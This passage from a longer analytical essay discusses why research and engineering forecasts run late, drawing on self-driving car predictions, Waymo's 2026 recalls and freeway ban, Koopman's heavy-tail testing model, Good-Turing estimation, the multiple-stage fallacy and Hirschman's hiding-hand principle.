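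Unpacking fits the direction of the gap. Researchers who have just thought about surgeons and the hardest job to automate have a demanding case in mind, much like the students who read about phonetic symbols. The idea that they carried over their first estimate fits less well. In 2016 the researchers expected machines to be able to drive trucks by about 2027, so starting from that date should have made their final forecast earlier.

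The surveys don't show whether the warm-up questions or the wording caused the gap, because the two groups differed in both. AI Impacts could separate the two by asking a random half of the first group about the four jobs before asking about high-level machine intelligence. If that half gave dates decades later than the other half, the warm-up questions would be responsible; otherwise, the word "occupation" would be the likelier cause.

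The surveys don't show that the later date is more accurate either, because neither event has happened yet. Students who listed their weekend purchases also gave a larger figure, and it was further from the truth.

### Parts that nobody can name

Suppose a plan lists a share c of the necessary work, and the planner's estimates for the listed parts add up to r times the time they will take. Then:

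planned time / actual time = r × c

Unpacking raises c by reminding people of work they know about, and segmentation often raises r, because people tend to overestimate short parts. Either can make a plan more realistic. If a task needs fifteen equal steps and the planner lists only ten, as in the earlier example, the estimates for those ten would have to be 50 percent too high for the total to be right. The office workers' separate estimates were at most 10 percent too high.

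A planner can recover forgotten steps by writing a longer list, using a checklist or asking a colleague. None of these helps with a hidden subproblem, a necessary step that nobody knew about at the time of the forecast. A researcher who divides a plan into fifty steps instead of ten gets a more detailed account of the known work, and may mistake the detail for completeness.

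## Why did self-driving cars take longer than forecast?

Developers of self-driving cars announced dates for their results and let the public see how close they came, which few research teams do. The table lists eight of their best-known forecasts. A safety driver is an employee who sits at the wheel and can take over.

| Who and when | Milestone | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Google's project, by then called Waymo, gave the public rides with a safety driver in 2017 and opened driverless rides to everyone in part of Phoenix in October 2020 |
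| Nissan, August 2013 | Several models with commercially viable autonomous driving | 2020 | Nissan's cars still needed an attentive driver in 2020 |
| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | A mass-produced car for ride services, with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint developer, Argo AI, in October 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
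| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | A car drives from Los Angeles to New York with nobody touching the controls | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| General Motors, November 2017 | A robotaxi service in dense cities | 2019 | Its Cruise unit opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022, and GM stopped funding them in December 2024 |
| Waymo, early 2018 | A driverless ride service for the public in Phoenix | 2018 | The service opened in December 2018 with safety drivers and dropped them for the public in October 2020 |
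| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

The forecasts by Brin, General Motors and Waymo came true in some form, but took about 1.6, 2 and 3 times as long as planned, respectively. Ford and Lyft gave up building their own systems, so their total delays can't be measured. The million cars Musk forecast are still far off. Waymo, the leader in the United States, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026).

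These forecasts are not a fair sample, since people remember a bold forecast better when it fails. The people who made them also wanted to attract investors and engineers, which gave them a motive to name early dates, much like the cities Flyvbjerg describes competing for railway money. Their own engineers might have given later dates in private.

### A hundred kinds of surprise, or a hundred thousand

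Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on an early self-driving car that crossed the United States in 1995. Koopman (2023) told Congress that the car covered 2,800 miles with hands off the steering wheel 98 percent of the time. He estimated that the industry had since spent perhaps $100 billion on the other 2 percent. The 98 percent figure also overstates the car's autonomy, because a person still worked the throttle and brake.

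His explanation is that driving has a heavy tail of rare situations. This tail describes how often each kind of situation occurs, whereas earlier sections dealt with how long a problem stays open. The two are connected because a developer who has to encounter and handle a huge number of rare situations will take a very long time.

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, illustrates this with two imaginary fleets. Each fleet drives a billion test miles and meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, or about 1,000 surprises in total.

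- In the first fleet, the surprises come in 100 kinds, each of which turns up once every 100 million miles. Testers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all.
- In the second fleet, the surprises come in 100,000 kinds, each of which turns up once every 100 billion miles. Testers see about 1 percent of them. After they fix those, the fleet meets an unsafe surprise every 1.01 million miles.

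The example extends to any amount of testing. If there are N equally common kinds and the developer fixes each one the first time it appears, then after m million test miles:

miles between surprises ≈ 1 million × e^(m/N)

The last column of the table adds a third fleet, in which half the surprises come from 100 common kinds and half from 100,000 rare ones.

| Test miles | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds | Half from each |
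|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.7 million | 1.001 million | 1.25 million |
| 1 billion | 22 billion | 1.01 million | 2.0 million |
| 10 billion | practically no surprises left | 1.11 million | 2.1 million |
| 100 billion | practically no surprises left | 2.7 million | 3.3 million |

*Average miles between unsafe surprises after testing*

The mixed fleet is probably the most realistic and also the most misleading for a forecaster. Its first 100 million miles of testing lengthen the distance between surprises by a quarter. After a billion miles, the distance is 2 million miles, but it would be about 9 million if the early rate of improvement had continued. The next nine billion miles add 5 percent. Testing removes the common kinds of surprise first, so quick early progress is a poor guide to how many rare kinds remain.

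The time needed also depends on how many kinds of surprise there are, which nobody knows. Making the fleet ten times safer takes about 2.3 million test miles per kind, or 230 million miles for 100 kinds and 230 billion for 100,000. If a developer's estimate of the number of kinds could be off by a factor of a thousand, so could its estimate of the time needed, unless the fleet grows.

Koopman invented these numbers for illustration, and his slide puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The example assumes that every kind needs its own fix, which is too pessimistic because a system that learns from data may handle a new situation that resembles an old one. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a short 2018 post, he agrees that generalizing from road data will help, but warns that a process of driving, failing and fixing might not work if the tail is heavy. The example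 also assumes that every fix works, which is too optimistic.

### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is now the best test of the argument. It runs driverless rides in 15 American metropolitan areas, and its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It limits each service to a mapped area, which it enlarges in steps. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes one such expansion in October. Stumpf relays a report that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later.

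On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymos had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market.

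Later that month Waymo issued two recalls, each of which seems to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. It has no fix yet and is keeping its cars off freeways. The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes the collision behind it, in which a Waymo was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software for that fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

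Waymo suspended its San Francisco Bay Area service in heavy rain on 18 November, when one of its cars blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. It paused the service again five days later, before forecast storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

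More cars on the road will produce more such reports even if each car is as safe as before. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June. At that pace, they would have driven about 22 million miles in the 40 days in which the closed-lane incidents occurred, or about 2 million miles per incident. Only some of those miles were on freeways, so the incident rate per freeway mile must have been higher.

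### Fixes that may not hold

Most drivers eventually encounter closed lanes, police officers, floods and school buses. In Koopman's example, a developer would have fixed the car's handling of each after it first appeared. Waymo tried to do this in at least two cases.

The first problem was school buses. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and then drove past it. Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November 2025 and recalled the cars that December. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

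The second was closed lanes. Waymo had recalled more than 3,800 cars in June 2026 because they might enter freeway construction zones (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Four months later its cars were entering closed lanes again.

In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman suggests that retraining may fail to remove a bad driving habit. He suspects that this is more likely when a single learned system handles everything from camera images to steering, because it is hard to tell which new data would change its behavior, but he calls this speculation.

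His other explanation rests on his definition of an edge case as anything that the training data underrepresent, including new combinations of ordinary things. A car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then drive on, even if a pedestrian has a hand on the pole. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. A stop sign on a school bus applies only while it is extended. The category "school buses" may therefore include hundreds of situations, and a developer may fix a few and encounter the rest later.

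The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Suppose each attempted fix has an even chance of working, and the developer tries again whenever the fault returns. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the car would still meet one every 150 million miles after a billion test miles. That is far worse than the 22 billion miles in the table, but still a large improvement. Unreliable fixes slow progress without stopping it if there are few kinds of surprise, but even perfect fixes barely help if there are very many.

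### Safer than people, on the roads it drives

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, whoever was at fault. Through June 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

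The first row works out to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The company did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that any researcher can check and methods from peer-reviewed papers. The gap is too large to be explained by chance.

The comparison has limits. The human figures leave out freeways, where Waymo had its worst trouble in November. None of the cities gets much snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human average also includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so a careful driver would be harder to beat. Deaths are too rare to compare yet. Koopman's slides assume one critical mishap per 100 million miles, which would mean fewer than three expected over Waymo's total mileage.

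Waymo's rate of airbag crashes also roughly halved over time. The company counted 34 in its first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The reduction in the table implies about 80 by June 2026, so the next 200 million miles had about 46, or 0.23 per million. Waymo was also adding new cities and streets, which may have been easier or harder than the old ones.

That improvement is consistent with Koopman's argument, because the mixed fleet in the table also improves quickly at first. A fleet can also be safer than human drivers despite a heavy tail. Speeding, drink, distraction and fatigue cause many human crashes, and a computer can avoid these even if it has never encountered rare situations such as a child dressed as a stop sign. A developer has to solve all the rare situations only if the standard is to handle everything.

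Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues that reducing total harm is only a starting point. Cruise's history supports him on how the public and regulators react. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked down, and dragged her along the road. California suspended its permits within weeks. General Motors gave up on robotaxis about a year later, and a better average safety record would probably not have changed that.

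### Human help and a smaller problem

Waymo and its competitors started service before their software could handle every rare situation. They limited the situations their cars could meet by choosing which cities and streets to serve and by stopping service during floods. They also hired remote assistants, who look through the car's cameras when the software's confidence is low and tell it, for example, whether a traffic light is red.

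Koopman thinks no robotaxi service is currently viable without these assistants except in tightly limited conditions, and says companies turned to them when they needed to expand without safety drivers. To see how much they can help, suppose the software in the fleet with 100,000 kinds of surprise flags nine surprises out of ten, and an assistant handles each of those safely. The distance between unsafe surprises immediately rises from 1 million to 10 million miles. Achieving the same gain by testing and fixing alone would take 230 billion miles, more than a thousand years of driving at Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026.

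The nine in ten figure is the weak point. Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they have not learned, so a car may drive on without calling an assistant. The assistant also needs to understand the scene, which can take tens of seconds, and still have enough time and control to act. The assistant can be wrong, and the car has no way to notice. A power cut or an earthquake could also confuse hundreds of cars at once, with too few assistants on duty to help them. Koopman traces every robotaxi incident in the news to a failure at one of these points.

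Remote help also affects the cost of the service. Needing one assistant for every two cars saves little over hiring drivers, while needing one for every hundred would make driverless rides cheap. The forecasts of the 2010s were about removing the driver, which a company can do while still paying many remote assistants.

### How much of the delay was the tail?

Some of the delay depends on what the forecasts meant. Waymo reached different versions of "self-driving" many years apart:

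| Milestone | When Waymo reached it |
|---|---|
| Members of the public ride with a safety driver | 2017 |
| Anyone in part of Phoenix can ride with no driver | October 2020 |
| The public can take driverless rides on freeways | November 2025, halted in November 2026 |
| Driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas | 2026 |
| Cars drive anywhere a person can, without remote help | Not reached |

Brin said that ordinary people would be able to "experience" self-driving cars within five years. He was on time, three years late or still wrong 14 years later, depending on which row matches what he meant. Zimmer's and Musk's 2019 forecasts were more specific, since they named a share of rides and a number of cars, and both were far off.

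Regulation explains little of the early delay. Arizona allowed driverless cars, and Waymo was testing there with nobody at the wheel from late 2017. Its public service still had safety drivers a year later, so the company itself was not ready. The California ban of 2026 delayed Waymo, but it followed repeated failures on the road.

Funding seems to have affected which companies kept going more than how fast the leading ones progressed. The industry raised perhaps $100 billion, and Ford and General Motors ended their programs after their target dates had already slipped. A company with less patient owners than Alphabet's might have closed Waymo too, leaving no driverless service to compare with the forecasts.

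The safety standard probably mattered more. Even after a car can drive, developers still have to show that it is safer than a person. In 2016 the research organization RAND estimated that this could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions (Fortune, 2016). Waymo passed the lower end of that range only recently. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, adds that each software update, perhaps released weekly, may invalidate some of the evidence from earlier miles. A plan that ended when the car could drive the route would have left out this work.

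Optimism, publicity and overlooking the work of proving safety could explain a delay of two or three years in launching a driverless service in part of one city, without any heavy tail. The heavy tail is the best available explanation for the delay in building cars that can drive anywhere without help, and that delay is still growing. Koopman thinks developers will probably not solve this problem in the foreseeable future, and that even catching enough edge cases to accept the remaining risk is "easily a decade away", if possible at all. He may well be right, but his view could still be a poor guide to when robotaxis will be common, because Waymo has expanded to 15 metropolitan areas without solving the problem.

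Waymo's planned growth will test the argument. If the fleet reaches 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, it should drive several times as many miles a year as it does now. If incidents per mile fall as the cars enter new cities, and the old faults stay fixed, there are probably fewer surprises than Koopman fears. If incidents rise in proportion to miles driven, the company will need to keep limiting where its cars go or keep paying people to help them.

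## Are the surprises in research only obstacles, or also shortcuts?

A surprise on the road almost always means more work for the developers of a self-driving car. In research, a surprise can also remove work, as when someone proves a theorem by an unplanned route. A forecaster who moves every date later to allow for the unexpected assumes that obstacles outweigh shortcuts, which is a much better assumption for some kinds of work than for others.

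### Steps that nobody can see yet

In his 2023 Second Thoughts essay *The AI Progress Paradox*, the software engineer Steve Newman argues that people cannot see the full size of some tasks until they have solved part of them. One of his examples is cancer. Researchers first needed drugs that could attack cancer cells. When drugs that worked for one patient failed for another, they realized that cancer is many diseases that share uncontrolled cell growth. They then had to protect healthy tissue, get drugs into the interior of solid tumors and stop tumors from mutating to evade treatment, a problem they could not study until they had treatments.

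A simple model shows what this does to a schedule. Suppose a plan lists ten steps, and each step that the team completes reveals r further steps on average. The expected total is then:

total steps = listed steps / (1 − r)

With r = 0.5 the project needs 20 steps, and with r = 0.9 it needs 100. At r = 0.9, a team that has completed the ten listed steps has found about nine new ones, and because those will lead to more, it still has about 90 to do. At r = 1, each step reveals one new step on average. If that number varies at random, the work will end eventually, but its expected length is infinite. The chance that it needs more than x steps then falls roughly as x to the power of −0.5, a power law with α = 0.5. Hidden subproblems can therefore produce a heavy tail even if every step is easy. Newman gives no figure for r, so these values are only illustrations.

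Phillip Armour, a columnist for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, distinguishes first-order ignorance, where a programmer knows that a question is open, from second-order ignorance, where the programmer doesn't know that the question exists. He thinks finding these unknown questions takes the most time. Asking people how much work remains therefore means asking them how much they don't yet know.

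He uses this to explain why programmers report that a task is 90 percent complete and then give the same answer for weeks. Part of the trouble is that they assume steady progress. Armour says that the output of a software project follows a Rayleigh curve, which rises to a peak and then tails off, so that a product is 90 percent complete when only about half the time has passed. On such a curve the unfinished share after a time t is:

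e^(−at²)

where a is a constant that sets the pace. If 10 percent is unfinished at time t, then 0.1⁴, or 0.01 percent, is unfinished at 2t. Armour's "halfway" is thus right if the team must finish practically everything. A manager who assumed steady progress would expect the last tenth to take another 11 percent of the time already spent, when it takes another 100 percent. The right curve removes this error, but a programmer still cannot place a project on the curve without knowing how much work there is in total.

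### Estimating what is missing from the list

A team can estimate how much it has yet to discover from how often new things still turn up. The statistician I. J. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published a rule for this and gave Alan Turing much of the credit. Good wrote about animals. If a naturalist catches N animals at random, and n₁ species appear exactly once in the catch, then:

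Pr(the next animal belongs to a new species) ≈ n₁ / N

To apply the rule to research, suppose that every week for 20 weeks, a laboratory logs the problem that took up most of that week.

| Main problem of the week | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Contaminated samples | 6 |
| Faulty detector | 4 |
| Late deliveries | 3 |
| Errors in the analysis software | 2 |
| Power cut | 1 |
| Cracked lens | 1 |
| Mislabeled chemical | 1 |
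| Flawed control group | 1 |
| Staff illness | 1 |

Five kinds of problem occurred only once in the 20-week log, so the chance that next week's main problem is a new kind is about 5/20, or 25 percent. This estimate comes from leaving out each week in turn and checking whether the same kind of problem appears in the other 19. It does for 15 of the weeks, but not for the five with a one-off problem.

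A team can use the estimate directly in its schedule. If it expects the known kinds of problem to take another 30 weeks, and new kinds will take up a quarter of the coming weeks, the remaining work will take about 30/0.75, or 40 weeks.

Good's formulas also correct the frequencies of the problems already on the list. The five kinds that appeared once made up 25 percent of the log, but their expected share of future problems is only about 2n₂/N, where n₂ is the number of kinds that appeared twice. Here that is 10 percent. The expected share is lower because the team met these five partly by chance, and it probably missed many others like them.

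The rule estimates the chance of meeting a new kind of problem much more reliably than the number of kinds still to come. *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* shows this with a computer simulation that draws five random samples of 100 items from 1,000 equally common kinds. The estimated chance that the next item is of a new kind ranged from 84 to 96 percent, while the true chance was always between 90 and 91 percent. The estimated number of kinds ranged from 575 to 2,450.

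Good adds that the rule works better the larger n₁ is, so an estimate from five one-off problems is very rough. A team that describes its problems in more detail will also get a higher estimate, because two weeks recorded as "faulty detector" become one "loose cable" and one "dead sensor". If no two descriptions match, the rule gives a 100 percent chance that next week's problem is new.

The rule also assumes a random sample, which is a more serious problem. Researchers meet problems in an order, and Newman argues that the later ones cannot appear until the earlier ones are solved. A laboratory that has only grown cells will have no entries in its log about giving a drug to patients, so its estimate of 25 percent would apply to more weeks of growing cells and would be too low for the whole project. The rule suits Koopman's fleets better, because a test car can meet any rare situation at any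 time. After 1,000 surprises, the ratio would be practically zero for the fleet with 100 kinds of surprise and about 99 percent for the fleet with 100,000.

### Why obstacles should outweigh shortcuts

A plan is usually the shortest route its author knows. When something forces a team off its plan, the alternatives it already knows are therefore longer, so only a route nobody had thought of can save time.

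Choosing the shortest route also introduces a bias. A researcher who compares ten approaches and picks the one with the earliest forecast finish date will often pick the one whose difficulties they most underestimated. The funder who picked the shortest of ten proposed schedules faced the same problem.

Also, a shortcut in a ten-year project can save at most ten years, while an obstacle can add any number. If a surprise is equally likely to cut the project to a third of its length or to triple it, the project takes either 3.3 or 30 years, an average of 16.7. As with the skewed durations discussed earlier, this moves the mean later but gives no reason to move the median.

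People also imagine success more readily than failure. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (2000), Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues asked 81 students to choose an assignment due within three weeks and describe how they would complete it. One group gave a realistic account, another described everything going as well as possible, and another described everything going as badly as possible. The students then predicted when they would finish if events went as they had described, and when they would really finish.

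| Average for each group | Realistic account | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems mentioned | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Finish if events go as written | 1.4 days early | 2.4 days early | 0.7 days late |
| Real forecast | 1.1 days early | 1.5 days early | 1.4 days early |
| Actual finish | 0.3 days early | 0.5 days late | 0.1 days early |

*Days are relative to the deadline*

The realistic accounts looked much more like the best case than the worst, and contained about one problem for every two students. Students who had just described six things that could go wrong gave nearly the same forecast as everyone else. Overall, 67 percent finished later than they had forecast, and 20 percent missed the deadline, though nobody had expected to.

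In another experiment, students wrote three accounts of the same assignment. The later accounts contained more problems, but only the date from the first one predicted their final forecasts. Putting the worst case before the best made no difference either. In that experiment, the best-case dates were more than two days too early on average, while the worst-case dates were about a third of a day too late, so the students would have done better to rely on the worst case.

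Students judged the pessimistic scenarios less plausible. But in a later experiment, people ignored pessimistic scenarios for their own tasks, however plausible, while they did consider them when predicting when somebody else would finish. Newby-Clark and colleagues attribute this to motivation. Asking a colleague to predict the finish date may therefore help more than asking the researcher to imagine setbacks.

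This is good evidence that people leave obstacles out of their forecasts of familiar tasks with a deadline. We can learn little from it about shortcuts, because students writing an essay are unlikely to discover that they didn't need to write it.

### Adding steps and choosing between routes

A new route can make whole steps unnecessary. Newman recalls that in the early days of computing, people assumed a machine would have to master thinking before it could play chess. Programmers then built good chess programs that had very little to do with general intelligence. A plan that began with working out how thinking works would have included decades of research that chess didn't need. The AI-found counterexample to the unit-distance conjecture likewise ended the search for a proof. Newman, whose essay is mostly about delays, accepts that particular tasks may be solved unexpectedly quickly for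 this reason.

Obstacles and shortcuts affect the time to solution through different mathematics. If n steps are all necessary and follow one another, their times add. If k routes each lead to a solution, and people try them at the same time, the time to solution is that of the fastest:

T = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ (all steps necessary)

T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ) (any route will do)

The problem is still open at time t only if every route has failed so far. If the routes are independent and each has the same survival function S(t), then:

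Pr(still open at t) = S(t)ᵏ

For a Pareto distribution with a minimum time m, S(t) = (m/t)^α, which gives:

Pr(still open at t) = (m/t)^(kα)

This is also a Pareto distribution, but with index kα instead of α, so more routes make the tail thinner. The mean is finite when k is greater than 1/α. The table uses α = 0.5 and a minimum of one year.

| Independent routes tried at once | Index of the fastest | Median | Mean | Chance of taking over 10 years | Chance of taking over 100 years |
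|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 years | infinite | 32% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 years | infinite | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 years | 3 years | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 5 | 1.15 years | 1.25 years | 0.001% | 1 in 10 billion |

Necessary steps, unlike alternative routes, make long delays more likely. If each of n steps has a small chance S(t) of taking longer than t, the chance that the whole sequence does is roughly n · S(t) when the tail is this heavy. If S(t) is 1 percent, ten necessary steps have about a 10 percent chance of taking longer than t, whereas two alternative routes have a 0.01 percent chance. Having a second, independent way to do each of the ten steps cuts their chance to about 0.1 percent, which removes nearly all the very long delays.

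In the table, each route has its own team. If one team divides its time among k routes, each takes k times as long. With three routes, the chance of taking over 100 years still falls from 10 percent to 0.5 percent, but the median rises from 4 to 4.8 years. With ten routes, very long delays practically disappear, but the median is 11.5 years. The team gives up some speed in the typical case to make very long delays much less likely, much as the backtracking program did when it restarted at random.

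Independence matters even more. Suppose the time for each route is the product of two quantities:

Tᵢ = C × Uᵢ

where C is a difficulty common to all routes, such as a missing branch of mathematics, and Uᵢ is peculiar to route i. The fastest route takes C times the smallest Uᵢ. Trying more routes shrinks the smallest Uᵢ and leaves C alone, so if C has a Pareto tail with α = 0.5, the time to solution has one too, for any number of routes. Varied attempts remove the delays that come from choosing the wrong approach. They do much less about a problem that is hard from every direction.

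### The multiple-stage fallacy

A planner who treats optional steps as necessary can forecast a date that is too late, or a probability that is too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was Nate Silver, the American statistician, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6 percent.

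By the following March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump about 74 percent. Yudkowsky traces such mistakes to three causes:

1. Each probability should assume that the earlier stages have already gone well. A candidate who has unexpectedly won four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought.
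2. There may be more than one way to reach a stage. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth stage.
3. People tend to choose middling probabilities, so a longer list gives a lower answer, and a skeptic is tempted to lengthen it.

The same arithmetic applies to research milestones. Suppose a forecaster lists ten steps toward a new technology and gives each an 80 percent chance of being complete by 2040.

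| Assumption about the ten steps | Chance that the technology exists by 2040 |
|---|---|
| All are necessary and independent | 11% |
| Three turn out to be unnecessary | 21% |
| The first has an 80% chance, and each later one 95% if the earlier ones succeed | 50% |
| Each can also be done in a second, independent way with an 80% chance | 66% |

A forecaster could defend any of these figures with the same list of steps and nearly the same probabilities, so the list alone gives little reason to prefer one figure over another.

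Yudkowsky's conclusion that nobody should reason this way is too strong. As several people who replied to his essay said, multiplying conditional probabilities is correct if the steps are necessary and the forecaster really does condition each on the ones before it. One recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, routinely broke questions into stages. Yudkowsky singles out Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, but its defenders could not find the alleged errors. Silver's case is also only one event, and things with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky allows that a low early estimate might have been reasonable. The gap between 25 and 74 percent after four stages is better evidence against Silver's method.

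A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake of judging an event too likely because there is a long list of alternative routes to it, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns. Twenty independent routes with a 5 percent chance each give a 64 percent chance that at least one works. If all twenty depend on the same untested idea, the chance may be close to 5 percent.

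### The hiding hand

In *The principle of the hiding hand* (1967), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that planners overlook shortcuts as regularly as obstacles. His main example was the Karnaphuli paper mill in what was then East Pakistan, which began operating in 1953. Bamboo from the nearby hills made up about 85 percent of its raw material. Around the end of that decade the bamboo flowered and died, which happens only once in 50 to 70 years. The dead bamboo fell apart when workers floated it down the river, and new shoots needed years to grow.

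The mill imported pulp for a while. Its managers then set up a network to collect bamboo from villages across the province, cut other timber, and began research on fast-growing trees. Hirschman thought the mill might end up with a more varied supply than it started with.

He drew a general principle from such cases. "Creativity always comes as a surprise to us," he wrote, so planners never count on it and underestimate their ability to solve problems. If they saw every difficulty in advance, they would turn down projects that they could complete. A "hiding hand" that conceals the difficulties therefore helps them, because underestimating the difficulties roughly offsets underestimating their own ability.

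Hirschman thought this works only if the difficulties appear after the planners have committed money and prestige, because otherwise the planners will give up. He contrasted two projects that met similar financial trouble. The backers of a British scheme to grow groundnuts in East Africa abandoned it after a few years, while the managers of a dam at Owen Falls in Uganda found new customers for its power. He also warned that people who rely on the hiding hand are more likely to undertake projects that fail, and hoped that they would soon learn to do without it.

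For forecasts of dates, his cases support the obstacle side more than he intended. By his account, ingenuity rescued an irrigation project in Peru and a pasture project in Uruguay, and both ended up more valuable than expected, but only after long delays.

Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied in 2016 that Hirschman's Hiding Hand usually does harm. They described a malevolent version that hides both high costs and low benefits, which is the planning fallacy on a large scale. Hirschman had studied eleven projects. Flyvbjerg tested the idea statistically on 2,062 infrastructure projects from 1927 to 2013, according to Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins in *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*. Flyvbjerg reasoned that if Hirschman were right, benefits would exceed their estimates by more than costs did, and planners would improve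 with experience. He found that the malevolent pattern was typical and Hirschman's was rare.

Several researchers objected to the test. Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, blames the method and defends the principle, which he takes to be describing how project managers think. *The Hiding Hand* (2018) accepts that Hirschman argued his case poorly but considers Flyvbjerg too quick to dismiss it. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, calls the test a straw man. His most practical complaint is that Flyvbjerg measured benefits in a project's first year, before later solutions could take effect. In his own sample of 161 World Bank projects, Ika found the benevolent pattern in 13 percent and the malevolent one in 3.1 percent. Flyvbjerg rejects that replication.

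Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins answered the complaint about first-year benefits by estimating costs and benefits over the whole life of 43 dams that the World Bank had helped finance. Of these, 23 cost over 10 percent more than planned. Fourteen of the 23 were still worth more than they cost, and the researchers credit these to the benevolent hand. The other nine lost money and count as cases of the malevolent hand. The fourteen gained about $11.3 billion in total, and the nine lost about $2.3 billion.

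This is weaker support for Hirschman than it looks. A dam can remain worthwhile despite a cost overrun because it was a very good project to begin with, and five of the fourteen had benefits no more than 10 percent above their estimates. Flyvbjerg's criterion is stricter, requiring benefits to grow by a larger factor than costs. By the figures that Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins print, only seven of the 23 dams meet it. They also measured a dam's benefits by the cost of generating the same power from fossil fuels, so a rise in fuel prices would raise the measured benefits even if nobody had solved a problem.

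The dispute is partly about definitions. Depending on the test, unexpected benefits made up for unexpected costs in a small minority of projects or in about a third. None of the tests supports the idea that ingenuity usually cancels out the obstacles, at least in construction, and none measured whether ingenuity saved time.

### How many ways are there to succeed?

Shortcuts are hard to find in dam and mill construction, because a builder who has started a dam must finish that dam. The balance between obstacles and shortcuts depends on how many requirements a solution must meet and how many different solutions people are free to try.

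Suppose a laboratory wants a new battery material that must meet ten requirements, such as being cheap, stable and easy to charge, and that each candidate has an even chance of meeting each one. About one candidate in 1,024 will meet all ten, so the laboratory has to test about 710 to have an even chance of finding one. If an eleventh requirement turns up, it has to test about 1,420, so each hidden requirement cancels the benefit of having twice as many candidates.

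A self-driving car is an extreme case, because a developer has only one design, or a few, and it must handle every situation on its roads. Nearly every surprise adds a requirement. An open conjecture is close to the opposite extreme, because it needs only a correct proof or counterexample, which can come from anyone and from any branch of mathematics. One mathematician's approach may turn out to need one unexpected lemma after another while somebody else settles the question in a different way. The solution can then come early even if almost everyone who worked on the problem was late by their own plan.

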